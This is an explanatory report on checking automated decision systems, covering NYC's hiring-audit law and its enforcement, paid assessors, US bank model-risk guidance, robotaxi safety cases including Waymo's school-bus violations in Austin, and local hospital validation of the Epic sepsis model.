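Researchers have mostly studied whether employers publish audits at all. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The paper does not conclude that the rest broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results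 may also have decided that the law did not apply to them.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases in the same group. These are unproven, but a few borderline judgments can't explain so wide a gap. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

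According to the comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, and those are the employers it most needs to find. Complaints help little, because candidates who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. A regulator that wants yearly checks therefore needs a list of who uses which tools to see which audits are missing. A hospital group has the same problem on a smaller scale if individual wards can buy their own AI tools.

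Neither investigation followed a tool from one yearly audit to the next, so they provide no evidence on whether repeated audits catch new bias. They show that a legal duty to repeat a check may not lead many organisations to report one. The law also bases the timing of audits only on how long ago the last one took place, so if a vendor replaces its model a week after an audit, the employer can use the old result for almost a year.

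### Assessors paid by those they assess

In most of these arrangements, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor. Critics argue that this gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, since clients that fail may move to a competing assessor. An assessor can be lenient without falsifying anything, for example by agreeing to a narrow scope, accepting the client's choice of test data or describing a serious fault as a recommendation.

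New York's law tries to prevent this by excluding auditors who helped to develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But it allows the client to pay for the audit. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law, and found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data, a problem the UK roadmap also reports.

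Assurance firms can partly justify taking fees from the companies whose products they assess. Public bodies rarely have the money or the specialists to test every product, and clients share confidential information more readily with a firm they have hired. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, and regulators manage the conflict of interest with professional rules and inspections rather than banning the fees. A firm that approves bad products also risks its reputation, although this deters it only if somebody later discovers the faults and connects them to the audit.

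These firms also have a commercial interest in the outcome. A law that requires yearly audits gives them repeat customers, and certifiers gain when buyers treat a certificate as proof of a good product. Accreditation bodies charge fees as well. The UK government has an interest too, since it wants the assurance market to grow and suggests it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but buyers should be wary when a firm recommends more of the service it sells.

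Some of the best evidence on paid assessors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people remeasure some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Auditors of AI systems may also be more honest than the Gujarat auditors were, but nobody has run a similar experiment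 on them.

A hospital can copy much of this design. It can choose the tester itself, pay a fee that does not depend on the result, and have its own pharmacists rescore a random sample of the drafts. Several hospitals could share the cost of testing the supplier's product, as long as each receives its own results as well as the pooled ones.

The drawback is that a firm working for the hospital may see only the finished drafts, while one working for the supplier may be able to examine the model, its instructions and its past failures. The hospital should therefore settle access before it buys, with a contract that lets a tester of its choice examine the supplier's test records and run the tool with its safeguards switched off.

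## How banking and road transport write their own rules

In banking and road transport, regulators leave much of the checking to the organisations that run the systems. A bank sets its own limits for how inaccurate a credit score may be, and a robotaxi company writes its own argument that its cars are safe enough for a city. Both sectors have detailed procedures for approving a system, monitoring it and reassessing it. But a bank may wait a year to learn that a model was wrong, while anyone watching can see a robotaxi's mistake immediately.

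### US guidance on bank models

For fifteen years, American banks checked their models against SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026, both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A model here uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This includes a credit score, but not a spreadsheet that adds up repayments or a fixed rule that rejects applicants under 18.

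The 2011 guidance advised banks to review every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no interval. The timing depends on what the model is for, how often it changes and what data are available, so each bank has to decide when to repeat the review.

### A credit score from approval to rerun

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting on a personal loan within a year. (All its figures are invented.)

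The bank first assesses the model's materiality, which depends on how much business relies on its output and how important its purpose is. This model decides who receives $2 billion in loans, so it needs rigorous checks. For a model that forecasts how many people will visit a branch, the bank might do little more than list it and watch for changes that would make it more material. Materiality measures importance to the bank. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a fault that causes the bank to refuse loans to a few hundred creditworthy people might rank low, even though it matters a great deal to them.

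Next, a validator who did not build the model examines its conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense for this use. The validator finds that all the training data come from years of low unemployment, so nobody knows how well the model will rank borrowers in a recession. The data also leave out applicants the bank refused, because it never learned whether they would have repaid, so the model may be unreliable for people like them. The validator asks the developers to test the model on loans from an earlier recession and to compare its scores with those of a second model.

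The developers may prefer to launch without this extra work. The agencies therefore want "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them corrected. A validator who can only write memos to the head of lending lacks that standing. Validation normally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start before validation is finished if it adds controls, such as a cap on total lending.

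A year after launch, the bank has enough results for outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened:

| Average predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 52 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 90 | 96 |
| 8% | 2,000 | 160 | 224 |

In the first two groups, chance could easily explain the differences. In the third, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 12, so the excess of 64 is more than five standard deviations. The real range of chance variation is wider, because defaults tend to rise together in a bad year. Suppose the bank breaks even on these loans at a default rate of 10%. It expected a profit at the predicted 8% but loses money at the actual 11.2%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, so the bank can recalibrate it. In the meantime, the bank can multiply the predicted risk in this group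 by 1.4, a manual adjustment to the model's output known as an overlay.

Between these comparisons, ongoing monitoring by staff covers changes in products, customers or markets that could make the model less accurate, and early signs of trouble such as borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. Suppose the bank then starts taking applications through car dealers. Under SR 26-2, sound practice is to consider further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use, but this bank has no outcomes for the dealers' customers. It could make a first batch of 1,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 3%. If the model is right, about 30 borrowers will default, and more than 41 defaults would be a warning. If the true rate is 5%, about 20 more borrowers will default than the model predicted, and the bank may not find out for most of a year.

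The bank could instead buy its score from a vendor, which might refuse to reveal the code or the training data. The agencies still treat validating the product as an important part of managing the risk. The bank can do much of this itself by running the vendor's score on past customers and checking who defaulted, but it will find conceptual soundness harder to judge without knowing how the model works.

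The agencies also want banks to consider the risk across all their models. If the credit score, the fraud screen and the model that sets card limits all use one company's credit records, an error in those records affects all three.

### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. A bank that skips outcomes analysis may therefore hear nothing from examiners until its loans go bad. The bank has a strong financial reason to find loans that default more often than expected, but much less reason to look for refused applicants who would have repaid, because they never appear in its losses.

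The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew 1997 advice specific to credit-scoring models and pointed to an earlier statement that community banks need not validate their models every year. There is a fair case for this, since a small bank with one simple score would gain little from a large bank's procedures. But if many small banks buy the same vendor's score and none validates it, they may all make the same mistake.

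A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements and feeds the summaries into its credit score, SR 26-2 covers the score and the quality of its inputs but gives no advice on how to test the language model. For that, the bank has to fall back on its general risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must themselves sort out many of the concerns about agents. In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future".

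Britain and Singapore define the scope differently. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority issued principles for model risk in 2023, which took effect in May 2024. They can cover language models, because a method can count as a model even if its output is qualitative. The principles apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and each bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole process. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that cover generative AI and agents. A bank active in all three countries would be unwise to leave its language models untested because of the American footnote.

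### How a robotaxi's safety case works

The central document for an automated vehicle is a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that the hospital wrote for its discharge tool. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what the case should cover, including maintenance and the vehicle's interactions with people. The company has to address a long list of topics or explain why they do not apply, and someone independent of the developers assesses the result. The standard sets no minimum score for driving.

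ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises flashing lights. Like AMLAS, it addresses safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring after release. A company could use it to gather evidence about a component, and use UL 4600 to argue that the whole vehicle is acceptable.

The case holds only within stated limits, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines this as the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. These conditions can include places, weather, times of day and types of road.

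Within those limits, the company attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in its case. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a breach means that the claim may be false. For the claim that cars stay stopped for school buses, the indicator could be the share of encounters in which a car passes the bus illegally, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure to support the claim that the rate is below this threshold. If the fleet meets 500 stopped buses a day, that takes 60 school days. The company therefore has to launch on evidence from simulations and test tracks, then use the indicator to check the claim on real streets. Other indicators can give earlier warnings, such as how often the software recognises a bus late or a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

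A new city changes the operating domain, so the team has to find the claims that depend on local conditions. School buses there may have different lights or an extra stop arm (the sign that swings out from the side of the bus), and the law on when to stop for them may differ. The team adds local examples to its tests and can begin with a safety driver behind the wheel.

A new software release raises doubts about every claim that depends on the changed code. The team reruns its stored scenarios, updates a few cars first and compares their indicators with those of the other cars. These checks may still miss a rare fault. If the new software illegally passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and the updated cars meet 100 stopped buses a day, the first failure will appear after ten days on average.

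Since 28 May 2026, Texas has enforced an authorisation requirement for commercial automated vehicles, which the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026). According to The Dallas Express, applicants themselves certify that their vehicles obey traffic law and can reach a safe state if the system fails. They do not need an outsider to approve their safety case, so a company that does not know about a fault can certify its vehicles in good faith.

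The department has more power after approval. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the department can restrict operations or revoke an authorisation. A letter from the Office of the Texas Governor adds that a company must update its filed information within 30 days of a material change, or the department may suspend the company immediately. An ordinary software release may not count as a material change, because the certificate the company signed could still appear true.

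### Robotaxis and school buses in Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to the recall report Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), the new predictions sometimes led the software to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

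Each part may have worked well in its own tests. The fault came from combining the parts, and appeared only when a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus. Waymo's report does not describe the tests that the release had passed, but those tests evidently did not detect the fault. The report mentions neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800, so the case is not evidence about how well those standards work.

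Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known example on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on. On the same date, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus near students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report of this incident led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

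The Atlanta incident also prompted the Austin Independent School District to review its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district could find the violations because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. Education Week (2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, so the failure was not limited to Austin. A city without cameras on its buses could have had as many violations without knowing.

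Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company distributed a fix between 5 and 17 November, so the first cars received it 44 days after the first known example. On 5 November it assured the school district, Austin ISD, that updates were in place. The district replied by letter on 20 November. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

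FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, before Waymo had finished updating its cars, so those five violations do not prove that the fix failed. But Waymo's assurance to the district was premature. Waymo also attributed only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin may have had another cause.

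### After the software fix

In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. According to the district's transport director, two or three more violations followed. The test could not have ruled them out, because a rare failure may not appear in four hours of stops and a car park lacks the traffic of a real street.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes, describes what happened next in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car would have passed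 a test of whether it stops for a bus. But the configured system also included the assistant and the question the assistant saw, and Waymo's recall report mentions no change to either.

By mid-January, the district's count had risen from 19 to 24. At the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, the roughly six weeks of school in between would have produced nine. Even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence that the fix reduced violations. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the board later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

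NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo and that the total number of incidents is not public.

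Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is compatible with the later incidents, which may have come mostly in the winter. If Waymo is right, Austin has had about 20 weeks of school without a citation, after five violations in about six weeks. That is far too long to be luck, so some later improvement probably worked, unless the cameras or the ticketing changed.

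### The request to stop

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. On 24 November the regulator asked Waymo, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had stopped or planned to stop operating during those hours, whether it had fixed the software, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall in December but declined to suspend service, telling the district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

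In Waymo's favour, no car had hit anyone while passing a bus because of this fault, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers. Human drivers set a low standard, since the district's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year and five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. But human drivers also meet many more buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of illegal passes per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, and nobody outside the company can check its claim without that number.

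Waymo could have kept its cars away from streets with bus stops at school times, which would have disrupted service less than a halt of more than eight hours a day. It has used narrower restrictions for other faults. When it found in 2026 that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. NHTSA also records that Waymo restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones.

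### Feedback, outcomes and the power to stop

| | Credit score | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| How soon a failure shows | Up to a year | Within seconds |
| Who sees the outcome | The bank, but only for loans it made | The company, and outsiders who have cameras |
| Who can stop the system | The bank, or regulators if its practices are unsafe or unlawful | The company, or state and federal regulators |

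Because feedback came sooner for the robotaxi, a fault could be found and repaired within two months, when the bank would still have been waiting for most of its defaults. The quicker feedback did less to protect students in the meantime, because the cars kept running. A bank that sees too many missed first payments can cut its lending the same day, and has a financial reason to do so.

In both sectors, people harmed by an error may have no way to stop it. A creditworthy applicant who is refused usually cannot tell that the model was wrong. The school district had video of the cars passing its buses but could only ask Waymo to stop. *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (TxDMV, 2026) announced a complaint process that has let Texans report serious safety concerns since June 2026. The department can restrict a company's operations.

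A company and a school district could agree on a stop rule before service begins. For example, after two confirmed passes in a week, the company would keep its cars away from bus stops at school times until it had found the cause and rerun its tests with the remote assistants included. The district would supply its camera footage, and the company would supply the number of encounters.

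## Whether local checks catch failures in hospital prediction models

Hospitals provide the best evidence on whether local checks find faults that a developer's tests missed, because hundreds of them run the same few models and some have published their results. The most closely studied model is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American medical-records company Epic Systems. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

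### What the vendor reported and what hospitals found

Epic released version 1 of its model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of later tests and found an AUROC of 0.65. AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and at the lowest the model ranked patients barely better than chance.

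The reviewers searched three databases for peer-reviewed tests of Epic's models published between January 2018 and August 2025. They screened 2,348 studies and kept 22, which covered more than 2.3 million patients. They then averaged the results for each model with a method that allows its true performance to differ between sites. Five models had enough studies to combine:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result |
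|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63, 0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54, 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51, 0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58, 0.65 |

The deterioration model did about as well as Epic had reported. So did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, though it had only one outside test (0.89, against Epic's 0.90). The readmission model did slightly worse than Epic had reported, and the other three did much worse. Some of the lowest results come from unusual groups of patients, such as people with COVID-19 for the deterioration model, so they are weak evidence of how the models perform on ordinary wards.

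For every model in the table, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so a hospital can't rely on either the pooled figure or the vendor's. Nine of the eleven results for the sepsis model come from a single network of hospitals, and their AUROCs cover the whole range from 0.54 to 0.72. AUROC was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of admissions) and highest at the two with the least (under 5%). A higher sepsis rate doesn't lower AUROC by itself, but patients with and without sepsis are probably harder to tell apart at a hospital where many patients are very ill. A network that tested the model at only one hospital could have badly misjudged how well it worked at the others.

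Patel and colleagues suspect that hospitals with poor results are less likely to publish them, which would make the pooled figures too high. They could also be too low, since a result that contradicts the vendor makes a more interesting paper. Most of the studies left out calibration, so the review can't show whether the models' probabilities were accurate.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. Version 1 had used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors usually order them because they already suspect an infection. Version 2 addressed this problem and lets a hospital tune the model on data from its own past patients.

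*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers version 2 of the model across 227,091 patient encounters, including emergency visits, at four American health systems. Two were large academic hospitals in Michigan and Oregon. The other two were Emory, a group of six academic and community hospitals in Atlanta, and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients. Each health system tuned version 2 before switching it on and kept version 1 running silently for comparison.

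To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis rate among scored patients | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

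Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and only 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. Epic's reported AUROC for version 2, between 0.83 and 0.86, roughly matched the sites' results this time, with Michigan just below that range and two sites above it. But a hospital could not have worked out from Epic's AUROC alone which threshold to use or how many of its alerts would be false.

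The researchers think version 2 is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than infections that develop in hospital. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. Patients at the two academic hospitals also had more complex conditions and stayed longer.

The study also found a local problem that has more to do with the laboratory than the model. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count result, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity in Michigan from 60% to about 42%. A new threshold would not help these patients, but faster blood tests might help some of them.

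### Why an alert is worth more in Oregon than in Michigan

The table's figures are enough to explain why an alert in Oregon is twice as likely to be correct as one in Michigan. For every 10,000 scored patients:

| | Michigan | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 410 | 640 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 246 | 384 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,590 | 9,360 |
| Of these, flagged (17% and 12%) | 1,630 | 1,123 |
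| All flagged patients | 1,876 | 1,507 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 13% | 25% |

The last figure differs from the published 26% only because of rounding. To find one patient with sepsis, staff have to assess seven or eight flagged patients in Michigan and four in Oregon.

The gap comes about equally from differences in sepsis rate and specificity. If Michigan had Oregon's sepsis rate but kept its own specificity, 19% of its flags would be correct, compared with 18% if it had Oregon's specificity but kept its own sepsis rate.

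MetroHealth's sepsis rate is less than half of Michigan's, yet its alerts are more often correct because the model wrongly flags only about 4% of its patients without sepsis. The online shop's fraud screen became less reliable when it moved to a shop with less fraud, but that calculation assumed the same specificity at both shops. Specificity varies between hospitals, and a hospital can find out its own only by testing.

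### Copying another hospital's threshold

A hospital without the staff for a local test might ask a neighbouring hospital which threshold it uses. Suppose Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37. Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would catch fewer at 37. If the model caught only 30% (an invented figure), it would flag 123 of the 410 patients with sepsis instead of 246. Michigan would also have fewer false alarms, so staff might well think the model had improved.

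If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of sepsis cases but flag many more patients without sepsis. Staff would notice this mistake from the extra alerts, but a threshold that is too high is more dangerous because they would not notice the missing ones.

Thresholds don't transfer well because the score is not a probability. A score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis, and after local tuning it may mean something different at each hospital. A vendor's suggested threshold is therefore only a starting point. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. On the figures above, that threshold would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

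*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model at its recommended threshold of 6 on 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments. When only sepsis within six hours of an alert was counted, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Even a hospital's own threshold can go out of date. In two studies of version 1 at the University of Michigan, both using a threshold of 6, 12% of alerts were correct in the first and 8% in the second. Patel and colleagues mention these studies as an example of how results differ between sites, although both took place at the same one. The sepsis rate fell from 6.6% to 4.9% between the studies, which would explain most of the difference. It may have fallen because the patients changed or because the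 researchers counted sepsis differently. A hospital should therefore check its threshold again when its patients or its way of counting sepsis changes.

One threshold may not suit all patients, even within one health system. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) silently ran a locally trained version 2 of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States. The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

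### How the definition of sepsis changes the result

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so anyone checking the model has to choose a definition. Dutta and colleagues compared three on the same 198,494 encounters:

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
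| SEP-1, for reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

If the hospitals had required an AUROC of at least 0.90, the model would have passed only under the SEP-1 definition. If they had required at least 10% of alerts to be correct, it would have passed only under Sepsis-3, the definition they had trained it on. A team that chooses its definition after seeing the results can therefore largely decide whether the model passes. The hospital should set both the definition and the acceptance threshold before seeing the results, and use the definition that most closely matches the cases in which it wants staff to act.

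The choice of patients matters as much. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Most of these patients were at very low risk, so the model could easily rank them below someone with sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89 for all encounters but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. A hospital that plans to use the alert on its wards would learn little from the higher figure. The mix of patients may also explain some of the differences between the four health systems, because the two with the highest AUROCs, Emory and MetroHealth, also had the shortest stays.

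A check can also give the model credit for repeating what doctors already know. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, an alert about sepsis adds little. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment. Version 2 did better. Under Sepsis-3, excluding scores that came after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower its AUROC. Excluding scores that came after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered it to 0.75.

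### Counting patients or counting predictions

Version 2 produces a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, or nearly 100 a day. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) showed that test results depend heavily on whether the tester counts patients or predictions. They used 31,951 hospital stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where an untuned version 2 was running silently.

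They first counted each stay once, by its highest score. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. Then they went through the same stays hour by hour, each time taking the highest score of the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. With an alert threshold of 25, the results were:

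| | By patient | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Part of the difference comes from repeated alerts. A patient without sepsis whose score stays high for two days counts as one false alarm in the first method and as dozens in the second. The first method also makes the model look better because patients without sepsis usually leave sooner, which gives the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

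The four-system study shows a similar pattern. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of high scores were correct. When they counted by patient, they treated an alert as successful if it came at any time before sepsis began. In Oregon, a quarter of the successful alerts came more than 81 hours before the sepsis, so early that they may have been unrelated to the infection.

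The right way of counting depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If a nurse uses them once a day to decide which patients to watch, counting patients is reasonable. If each high score interrupts a doctor, the hospital needs to know how many interruptions are useful. Tuttle and colleagues accept that different methods may suit different uses and recommend reporting results by prediction as well as by patient.

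Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for several hours, and the two studies lead to different advice about this. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing because it greatly reduced the number of alerts in their simulation, though it did not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUROC by prediction from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can hide a later alert that comes just before the sepsis. This matters less if staff keep watching the patient after the first alert, but the figures don't measure whether they do. A hospital that silences alerts should include the silencing in its test, because it is part of the configured system.

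### How often hospitals check

These studies come mostly from large health systems with their own researchers. For other hospitals, the best evidence is an annual survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024. Among those hospitals:

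| Kind of check | At least a few models | All or most models | All or most models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | Not asked |

The share of hospitals that check most of their models is growing, but many still do not check them fully. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which analyzes the same survey, found that 47% of hospitals with predictive models carried out all three kinds of check on most or all of them, while 33% did not carry out any of the three on most of their models.

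There are large gaps between types of hospital. These are the shares that checked all or most of their models in 2024:

| | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Members of a hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Other hospitals | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
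| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Money and staff probably explain much of this. Paige Nong, who led an analysis of the 2023 survey, warned in the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases* that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients, while many richer ones design and test their own. Even large organisations may lack the facilities to test models. According to *CCM and KLAS Research Report* (Pennic, 2026), 93% of health systems use AI, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it.

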